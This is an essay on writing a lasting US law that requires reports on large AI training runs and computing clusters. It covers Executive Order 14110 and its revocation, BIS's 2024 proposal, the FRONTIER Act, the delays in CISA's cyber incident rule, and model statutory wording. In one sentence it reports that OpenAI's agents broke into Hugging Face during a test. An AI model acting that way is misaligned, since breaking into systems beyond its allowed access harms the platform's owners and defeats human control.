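# How to write a lasting US law on reporting AI training runs and computing power

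## The 2023 reporting requirement and why it could be cancelled in a day

A compute reporting requirement is a legal duty to tell a government about very large AI training runs, or about computing clusters powerful enough to carry them out. The United States had one for about a year. President Joe Biden ordered it on October 30, 2023, in Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department sent companies the first mandatory questionnaire in January 2024, and in September 2024 it proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the order, ending the requirement. As of December 2026, nothing mandatory has replaced it, and no federal statute requires a company to report a training run or cluster of any size.

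### Training runs and why laws count operations

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by a process called a training run. The computer starts with roughly random weights, has the model predict a piece of data (such as the next word in a sentence), measures the error, and adjusts every weight to reduce it. It repeats these steps across a very large amount of text or other data. Developers usually follow the training run with smaller rounds of training, called fine-tuning, which teach the model to follow instructions or improve it at particular tasks.

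All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding, so an engineer can total up the operations. For a standard language model that uses all its weights at every step, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word-pieces in the training data)

The six comes from two operations per weight to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion word-pieces would take roughly 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

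Lawmakers like to use the number of operations because a company knows it before the run begins. The developer has to buy or rent the chips well ahead and plans the run around a set number of operations, whereas nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. More operations have also tended to produce more capable models, but the tendency is loose, so the count is only a rough proxy for danger.

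### Who can undo an order, a regulation and a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over them. A later president can revoke it by signing another order, without notice, a vote or stated reasons.

A regulation, or rule, is binding text that an agency issues under a delegation, meaning words in a statute that give the agency power to make rules. In rulemaking, the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. To repeal a final rule, the agency ordinarily must repeat these steps, and people harmed by the repeal can challenge its reasons in court. A proposed rule binds nobody, and the agency can simply drop it.

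A president cannot repeal a statute. Repeal takes another act of Congress, which usually requires a majority in both chambers and sixty votes to end debate in the Senate. A president who dislikes a statute can enforce it weakly, but its requirements remain law for the next president to enforce.

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023).

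One duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held a model's weights and how they guarded them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies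 had to include any results they had on help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The other duty covered hardware. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster, its location and its total computing power, whether or not the owner was training anything.

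Biden left the exact technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to define them in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Default figures applied in the meantime:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
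- a cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences are far smaller than chatbots, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them. A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so the cluster threshold covered facilities that could finish a reportable run in weeks.

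Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. For this part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a 2015 declaration of a national emergency over cyberattacks.

### The Defense Production Act as the legal basis

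The order based the duties on developers and cluster owners mainly on the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Covington's client note *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to let presidents steer industry toward defense needs. It also empowers the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 had delegated this power in 2012 to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, was responsible for it.

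BIS already had regulations for surveying defense-related industries under the Act, so it could start without writing new ones. On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Major AI developers and providers of computing power had answered by September 2024, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. So the requirement worked at least once, though it rested only on an old statute and an executive order.

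The drawback was that every question had to serve the national defense. BIS later justified its questions about safety tests by saying the government needed to know which models military suppliers could rely on, and its questions about cybersecurity by saying an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. It also mentioned that adversaries might use the models to build weapons, but even there the stated purpose was to prepare the defense industrial base. A statute written for AI reporting could just state the danger and require the report.

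### The proposed rule of September 2024

A one-time survey quickly becomes outdated, so BIS proposed a standing reporting system. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal on September 11, 2024, with comments due by October 11.

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, they would have had to email BIS if they were carrying out a reportable activity or planned one within the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven to answer follow-up questions. A company that had filed once and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive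 quarters before it could stop.

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If all 15 filed, each would spend around 330 hours a year, which is trivial for companies of that size. The estimate could start at zero because, as BIS noted, 10^26 operations was more than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024.

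BIS based its draft on the order, but the two differ in several places, and some of the differences matter for anyone copying the language.

For clusters, BIS raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center. This would have widened the requirement, since a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading one cluster over several buildings. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the draft rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the draft rule would not have required a company to report a cluster it already owned.

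BIS kept the 10^26 threshold for models but moved biological models, which had a threshold of 10^23, out of the rule and into a separate survey. It applied the reporting duty to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whereas the order had referred to models trained with that much computing power. The draft defined training to include fine-tuning but did not make clear whether a company had to add together several runs on the same model.

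BIS also settled two counting questions that the order had not addressed. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which is worth specifying because counting them as one would halve every total. BIS measures a cluster's speed "without sparsity", meaning without skipping zeros, a shortcut that lets chipmakers advertise higher speeds.

BIS listed four subjects for its questions and said the order mandated all of them, but the order lists only three. The fourth was a catch-all for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. An agency that stretches its instructions this way risks a lawsuit, so a drafter who wants the agency to have a catch-all should put one in the statute.

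### The revocation, link by link

The comment period closed 101 days before the change of president. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took the oath.

That day he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda by the White House's later count. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list in the Federal Register (2025), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border, climate policy and the burden of regulation, but does not mention AI.

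One line in a list of revoked orders was enough to cancel the requirement because a company's duty to report depended on four things in sequence: the Defense Production Act, the 2012 delegation of its survey power to Commerce, Biden's instruction to use that power on AI, and Commerce's own action under the instruction. Trump removed the instruction, so Commerce still had the survey power but no direction to use it on AI developers. Its survey was already over and its proposed rule had never been binding, so there was no regulation to repeal through rulemaking. Trump also directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The survey power was also less secure than it looked, because it lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it.

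A fair amount of the legal basis for the 2023 scheme survived. Executive Order 14148 did not rescind the 2012 delegation, and it contains a standard clause preserving the authority that statutes grant to agencies, so Commerce kept its power to survey industry for as long as the Act lasted. The 2015 cyber emergency, the basis for the cloud provisions, also continued. Trump confirmed this to the Speaker of the House in a letter of March 17, 2025, published with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later president could therefore legally restart much of the 2023 scheme by executive order, and the next president could revoke it the same way.

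A final rule would probably have saved the requirement only for a while, judging by what happened to another BIS regulation. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips around the world. It was an interim final rule, meaning that the agency issues binding text first and takes comments afterwards. Companies were due to start complying on May 15. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) records that Commerce began to rescind the rule on May 13. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who by then ran BIS, told staff not to enforce it, even though the formal notice of rescission had not yet been issued. A final reporting rule would have been in the same bureau, under the same official.

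### The voluntary arrangement of June 2026

The Trump administration eventually set up a way for the government to examine advanced models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered based on classified tests of hacking ability, so the number of operations used in training has no formal role. The framework does not provide for notices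 of planned training runs or reports on computing clusters.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites one person familiar with the talks, who said that some participants pushed for a mandatory framework and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured both the voluntary version and the 30-day limit. The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. That clause limits what agencies may do under that one section, but it does not bind Congress, and a duty to file a report is not a license or a permit.

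The obvious weakness of Order 14409 is that a company can stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists this as a possible gap in coverage, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review window too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not define "covered frontier model". The briefing treats mandatory federal testing before release as an open question for Congress. The order is also an executive order, so a president can revoke it as easily as Biden's.

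### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, known as the FRONTIER Act, comes closer than any other bill to putting federal oversight of frontier AI into statute. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. The sponsors developed it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office.

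The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of September 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill that month. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The progress of other AI bills gives little reason to expect quick passage. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

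The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and count affiliated companies together.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; a report to Commerce within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident |
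| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration with Commerce; a summary, normally every three months, of risks from its own internal use of its models |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization, which reports at least every six months |

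A developer has to pass both money tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $20 million would stay in the lowest one. The 10^26 figure comes from Biden's order, but the bill removes the order's ambiguity about fine-tuning. It expressly adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

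These duties are substantial, and in several respects they go beyond the 2023 requirement, which involved no outside audits or public documents. But the bill does not require developers to report training runs or clusters. It uses computing power only as a threshold for deciding whom it covers. Registration comes closest to a training-run report, because a large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model without a current statement on file. That statement gives the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, but not the model or the run's size, dates or location.

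Suppose a company plans to begin a training run above the threshold in March and release the model in October. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have heard about the run the previous October, or by January 15 if the company made its plans late, and could then have asked how the company was protecting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company in the lowest tier would file nothing until the October release unless an incident came first, and it might never file if it never released the model. A large developer would have registered by then, and its summaries of internal risks might mention the new model once staff began using it. A company that rents out its enormous cluster but trains no frontier model of its own has no duties under the bill.

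## Writing a reporting duty that binds without further action

The FRONTIER Act contains neither a training-run report nor a cluster report, so a drafter who wants them has to write them. The text for each must specify who files, which event triggers the filing, when it is due, what it contains, when to update it, and which records to keep. BIS's 2024 proposed rule covers all of these except records, so its text is a good place to start. But BIS assumed it would be there to run the system. A lasting statute has to work even if the agency does nothing, and some of BIS's choices would not work in that case.

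### Who files

The company that trains the model should file the report, since nobody else knows how large the run is or what it is for. The law should define the filer as anyone who conducts or plans the run. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer is too narrow for this purpose because it covers only companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. Under that definition, a newcomer planning its first large run has no duties until the run begins.

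The proposal in the Federal Register covered only companies organized under US law. Neither a foreign company renting chips in Texas nor a subsidiary that a US company incorporated abroad would have had to report a training run. The simplest fix is to cover any run that uses computers in the United States, plus any run by a US company or an entity it controls, wherever the computers are.

It is harder to decide whether cloud companies should file too. The argument for requiring it is that a developer's own report is hard to check, and if a developer doesn't file, the agency has no other document that would reveal the omission. A cloud company knows who rented the chips, how many and for how long. It often can't tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one for users, but it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. For example, a customer renting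 a cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for 30 days could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If no training-run report matches that rental, the agency has a reason to ask what the chips were used for.

However, many large rentals are for running finished models, so the agency would chase a lot of false leads. Cloud companies would also have to hand over parts of their customer lists, and the check would miss developers that train in their own data centers. Two recent state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. California's earlier SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That bill had more controversial parts, including a mandatory shutdown capability,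 so the veto is weak evidence about how cloud reporting would fare on its own.

A separate cloud filing is probably unnecessary. A cloud company with a large cluster would have to file a cluster report anyway, which can include a line naming customers who rented enough capacity for a reportable run.

### The triggering event and the deadline

Finished runs are the easiest to report accurately, because the company knows how many operations it used. But by then the weights exist and someone may already have stolen them. If the report is due when a run starts, the company's logs will confirm the date. Only a report on a planned run reaches the government in time to ask how the company intends to protect the weights, which is why BIS wanted reports on anything planned within six months.

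Companies change their plans, and a company reluctant to file could say it had not decided yet. Making the report due a fixed time before the run begins, such as 30 days, removes most of this problem because nobody has to prove what the managers intended. A company that decides quickly may have to wait a few weeks, but runs of this size need chips that it has to arrange well in advance anyway. The statute also has to deal with runs that unexpectedly grow past the threshold, for instance because the developer adds more fine-tuning than planned.

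BIS used a quarterly calendar, which is convenient for companies but leaves long gaps between reports. Suppose a company had decided on April 16 to start a training run that day, on a cluster at the reporting threshold that achieved a third of its theoretical speed. A run of 10^26 operations would have taken about 35 days and ended around May 21. The company's next notification would have been due on July 15. With 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions, it could have sent the details as late as mid-August, nearly three months after the run ended.

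Clusters change more slowly, so reporting on a fixed schedule suits them better. The duty should apply to any company that holds a large cluster, even if it acquired the cluster before the law passed. A first report within 30 days and an update twice a year would be enough.

### Contents, updates and records

BIS's proposed notification required almost no information, because BIS planned to get the substantive information from follow-up questions. If BIS had sent no questions, a company could have complied with one email saying that it planned a training run. A statute should therefore list the required facts itself and let the agency ask for more.

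The list should be short and limited to things the company already knows: dates, expected operations, locations and how it protects the weights. Safety test results belong in a closing report, since they don't exist before the run. The reported information is also commercially secret. BIS could rely on the confidentiality provisions of the Defense Production Act, but a new statute needs its own. The FRONTIER Act exempts its independent assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records, but not its incident reports.

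A law can require companies to update their reports on a fixed schedule or only when something important changes. The second option produces less paperwork, but with a schedule, a missing report is grounds for suspicion. Under BIS's proposal, a company that had reported once and then stopped would have had to keep confirming by email that it had nothing to report. For training runs, an opening report, a closing report and a duty to correct errors cover most of what the government needs.

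Record-keeping deserves more attention than it gets, because it depends less on the agency than any other part of the system. A company can keep its logs even if Commerce ignores its reports, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still demand the logs from a 2027 training run and recompute its operation count. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to keep the full text of each audit for as long as its model is in use, plus five years. A similar period would work for the records used to calculate an operation count.

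### Self-executing duties and duties that depend on a rule

A reporting duty is self-executing, meaning it binds companies without further action, if Congress writes "a company shall report its training runs to the Secretary". If Congress instead writes "the Secretary shall issue regulations requiring companies to report their training runs", the law binds only the Secretary, and companies don't have to report under it until the Secretary issues the regulations.

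Many statutes fall between the two. Congress places the duty on companies but leaves the agency to supply something the duty cannot work without, such as a definition, a form or a start date. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, for example, lets the Treasury require reports from banks. Its penalties apply only to violations of Treasury regulations, so if the Treasury had written none, nobody could have been penalized.

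A deadline for an agency to write a reporting rule is a weak substitute for a duty that the statute places directly on companies. When an agency misses a statutory deadline, usually nothing happens automatically. Someone with standing can ask a court to order the agency to act, but the companies waiting for the rule have little reason to want it sooner. Rulemaking does have advantages, since an agency can consult the industry, fix mistakes and adapt to new technology, while Congress may not return to a statute for a decade.

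### The 2022 cyber incident reporting act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows how long a reporting duty can take to bind. Congress passed it in March 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline hacks had raised concern that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major attacks. Operators of critical infrastructure were to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

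Both deadlines are in the statute, which the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets out. So is a detailed list of what a report must contain, down to the address where a victim had to send the ransom. But Congress addressed the list to CISA, as a set of things its rule had to include, and left the agency to write:

- the description of which types of organizations have to report;
- the criteria for which incidents count, since under the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) an incident qualifies only if it satisfies the final rule;
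- the form and manner of reports;
- the details of which data companies must preserve, and for how long;
- the date on which the duties take effect.

The last item alone would have stalled reporting, because even a hospital or pipeline operator that knew it was covered would owe no report until CISA set a date.

Congress gave CISA 24 months, until March 15, 2024, to propose a rule, and 18 months after publication to finish it. CISA published the proposal on April 4, 2024, about three weeks late, so the final rule was due on October 4, 2025. A month before that deadline, the government's regulatory agenda listed the final rule for May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the target was September. That spring, a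 lapse in funding for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had delayed meetings with the affected industries.

The CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. On November 10, more than four and a half years after the law's enactment, the rule was still pending and only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA already had a reporting portal, and on November 9 it launched an improved web form there that private companies could use voluntarily.

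Congress had a reason to delegate so much. The act applies across 16 sectors, and deciding which water utilities and clinics are important enough to report is detailed work. Coverage was also disputed. Mascellino notes that many comments on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. AI training is a much easier case. BIS thought in 2024 that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds. Congress can define a group that small in a paragraph, so it has little reason to delay the reports over who is covered.

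### Which FRONTIER Act duties would bind on their own

The FRONTIER Act depends partly on further agency action. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists three sets of regulations due within 180 days: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing of independent assessors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The bill also gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set up two confidential reporting channels, one for incidents and one for catastrophic risks. All three sets of regulations need public notice and comment. CISA has missed its 42-month deadline for a single rule, so expecting an office that does not exist yet to finish three sets in six months is very optimistic.

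Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027. Its 180-day deadlines would fall on August 28, 2027. The table shows what a developer already large enough for every tier would owe on March 1, 2028, if the agency had done nothing. The starting dates come from the U.S. House of Representatives text.

| Duty | When it starts | In force on March 1, 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report with each new model | On enactment | Yes |
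| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | On enactment | Yes |
| Published safety framework | One year after enactment | Yes, due that day |
| Yearly outside audit | One year after enactment | Yes, with an auditor hired by that day |
| Registration with Commerce | One year after enactment, on a form the agency prescribes | Doubtful |
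| Report to Commerce within 72 hours of learning of an incident | When the agency opens its incident channel | Probably not |
| Regular summary of risks from internal use | When the agency opens its risk channel | Probably not |
| Continuing independent assessment | One year after the agency first licenses an assessor able to take on the work | No |

The company's duty to publish a framework would bind even if the agency never set minimum requirements, because Congress lists the framework's contents in the bill and requires the company to publish it on its own website. The agency's requirements would add to that list. The audit duty doesn't depend on the agency either, although the first auditor might have little to examine, since the company could publish its framework the day it hires the auditor.

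The 72-hour report depends on the agency acting first. The bill requires the developer to submit it "through the mechanism established under subsection (g)(1)", the incident channel that the agency has to build. Until that channel exists, a developer can argue that it has no duty to report. A court might decide that Congress would have wanted the developer to send a letter instead, but the bill doesn't provide for one. The 24-hour report goes to any law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, so developers can submit it from the first day.

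Under the bill's registration requirement, from March 1, 2028, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current statement on file, in the form the agency prescribes, and has paid the agency's fee. Read literally, this would require every large developer to stop work if the agency never prescribed a form. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, and a careful company would send a letter with the four items the bill lists, but a company's right to operate should not depend on whether the agency has issued a form.

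The independent assessment, the most demanding duty in the bill, has no final deadline and would never begin if the agency licensed no assessors. Even if the agency issued its licensing rules on August 28, 2027, and licensed an assessor the same day, very large developers would have until August 28, 2028, to hire one.

If the agency is idle, the information still available is mostly what companies publish themselves. This is a reason to use publication wherever possible, but a planned training run is too sensitive to announce publicly.

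The bill also has a cross-reference error. It defines a frontier developer by computing power that meets the specifications in "subsection (l)" of section 2, but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). Someone evidently changed letters to numbers and missed the references, since l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth paragraph contains the 10^26 figure. A court would probably work that out, but every duty in the bill depends on the definition, and the error matters more if the agency never issues a rule to clear it up.

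### Model wording with a default form

Congress has dealt with the missing-form problem before. A 1986 law on hazardous chemicals, passed after the Bhopal disaster in India, gave the Environmental Protection Agency three months to publish a form for companies' chemical inventories. If it did not, companies had to supply the same information "by letter". Companies must also report toxic releases by postmarked letter if there is no official form. If the agency failed to set a threshold for a listed substance within 30 days, the threshold became two pounds, which was low enough to give the industry a reason to want the agency to set one.

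The following text applies that idea to training runs and clusters. The numbers are the 2023 defaults, used here as placeholders.

> (a) TRAINING-RUN REPORT. Beginning 90 days after the date of enactment of this Act, a person that conducts a covered training run shall file an opening report with the Secretary of Commerce at least 30 days before the run begins. If that deadline falls before this subsection takes effect, or before the person learns that the run will be covered, the opening report is due 10 days after the later of those events. The person shall file a closing report by the earlier of the 30th day after training stops and the day anyone first uses the model for a purpose other than training or testing.
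>
> (b) CONTENTS. An opening report shall state the person's legal name and a contact; the planned start and end dates; the expected number of operations; the address of each data center; and the measures protecting the model's weights. A closing report shall state the actual dates and number of operations, who holds the weights, and the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities.
>
> (c) CLUSTER REPORT. A person that owns or operates a covered cluster shall file a report within 30 days after the later of the date subsection (a) takes effect and the date it first owns or operates the cluster, and every January 15 and July 15 while it owns or operates the cluster. The report shall state the owner and operator; the address of each building; the number and type of chips; the cluster's maximum speed; and each customer that in the past six months rented enough capacity to perform 10^26 operations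 at maximum speed.
>
> (d) FORM. The Secretary may prescribe a form, which may add to these contents but may not omit any. When no form is in effect, the person shall file by signed letter or email to the Secretary. The lack of a form, a regulation or an office to receive reports does not excuse or delay a report.
>
> (e) CORRECTIONS AND RECORDS. A person shall correct a report within 15 days after learning that it is wrong or that a stated fact has materially changed, and shall keep for five years a copy of each report and the records behind its figures.
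>
> (f) OTHER LAWS. A person need not wait for a reply before beginning a run. Reports are exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5, United States Code. Subchapter I of chapter 35 of title 44 does not apply to this section.
>
> (g) DEFINITIONS. A covered training run is the use of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train one model, counting all training by the same person, its affiliates and its contractors, if any of the computers are in the United States or if a US company, or an entity it controls, conducts the run. A covered cluster is a set of networked computers, in the United States or under the control of a US company, with a theoretical maximum speed for AI training above 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity.

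The effective date and reporting deadlines in this text don't depend on anything the agency does. If Congress enacted the text on March 1, 2027, it would take effect on May 30. Companies that already held a large cluster would have to report it by June 29, and a company starting a training run on September 1 would have to report the run by August 2.

The word "whenever" in subsection (d) covers both an agency that never publishes a form and one that publishes a form and later withdraws it. The 1986 wording covers the first case but leaves the second open. The customer threshold in subsection (c) uses maximum speed so that a cloud company can apply it without knowing what the customer was doing. A real run at a third of maximum speed needs three times as much rented capacity as one at full speed, so a customer that split a run of 10^26 operations evenly between two cloud companies would still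 appear on both lists.

The last sentence of subsection (f) deals with the Paperwork Reduction Act. As BIS noted in the Federal Register, people can't be penalized for ignoring a federal information request covered by that law if it lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. The budget office can approve a request for no more than three years at a time, so a later administration could weaken a reporting system by letting the number lapse. In tax cases, courts have refused to accept the lack of a valid number as a defense when the statute itself creates the duty, but an explicit exemption would be simpler than relying on that argument. The partial exemption Congress gave CISA in 2022 lifted the approval steps but did not list section 3512, which contains the bar on penalties. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption.

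## Choosing the agency that receives the reports

Even when the statute itself imposes the duty on companies, someone in government has to receive the reports, read them and notice when one is missing. The sample wording above names the Secretary of Commerce, whose department ran the 2024 survey. Other bills would give similar work to the Energy Department, the Defense Department or a new office.

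The workload is modest. Suppose 40 companies each carried out four covered training runs a year and held 100 large clusters between them. With two reports for each run and two a year for each cluster, they would file 520 reports, about two per working day. Twenty people could read those carefully, so the size of the agency matters less than:

- whether it can already compel companies to answer questions, which gives it practice and a fallback if the new law runs into trouble;
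- whether it has investigators and lawyers who bring cases;
- whether it can keep secrets from foreign intelligence services, since the reports would show where the most valuable model weights are and how their owners guard them;
- whether its staff can tell a plausible operation count from a false one;
- whether it has other goals that would tempt it to misuse the reports or ignore them;
- how easily a Secretary or president could reorganize it or let its staff go.

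### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Money and staff | Power to compel AI companies today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | $235 million for 2026 | Yes, while the Defense Production Act is in force | Also runs export controls, which are entangled with trade policy |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million for 2026 | None | No statute establishes it |
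| Energy Department | About $50 billion, half of it for the nuclear weapons agency | Only on energy use | Works as a partner of the companies that would report |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | About 2,400 staff at the end of 2025, down from about 3,400 a year earlier | Very little until its incident rule takes effect | Has lost staff and missed its own rule deadline |
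| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | About $426 million in 2025 and 1,300 staff in 2024 | Yes, by ordering special reports | Little work with classified material |
| A new office | Nothing until Congress provides it | Whatever the statute grants | Has to hire everyone first |

BIS is the strongest on legal power and enforcement. Its special agents investigate chip smuggling and can make arrests, and its engineers already work out how fast chips are. Its budget rose from $191 million in 2025 to $235 million in 2026.

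BIS's other work is a drawback. The US uses BIS rules as bargaining material in trade talks. In November 2025, for example, BIS suspended a new rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year as part of a truce with China. Export controls can also apply to AI models themselves. Around the start of July 2026, the Trump administration lifted controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending a standoff that, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), affected AI politics in Washington and abroad. A company in a dispute like that would have good reason to tell BIS as little as possible about its next training run.

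Congress could restrict how BIS uses the reports. The 2022 cyber incident act, for example, bars agencies from regulating a company on the basis of information they got solely from its incident report. Copying that rule in full would go too far, because it could stop BIS from acting when a report revealed poorly secured model weights in a foreign data center. A narrower ban on using reports in trade negotiations or contract disputes would deal with most of the worry.

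The Energy Department is better than any other civilian agency at keeping secrets and running large computers. Its 17 national laboratories include the ones that design nuclear weapons, and some of the world's fastest supercomputers are at these labs. Laboratory staff could judge whether a claimed operation count fits the hardware. The department's statistical arm can also require companies to answer surveys about energy use, which would help it find unreported clusters. A cluster at the 2023 threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. Newer chips need less power for the same speed, so power use will become less useful for finding clusters over time.

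Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Department of Energy for their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would give the department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a model and, on request, give the department code, training data, weights and details of the training. That is far more than a training-run report requires, but the department would still need to know which developers to ask, and it could learn that from mandatory reports.

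The Energy Department's weakness is that it wants AI developers to succeed. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, the department signed agreements with two dozen organizations, including leading AI companies. Congress faced the same conflict in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission because promoting nuclear power and regulating it interfered with each other. The promotional half later became part of the Energy Department.

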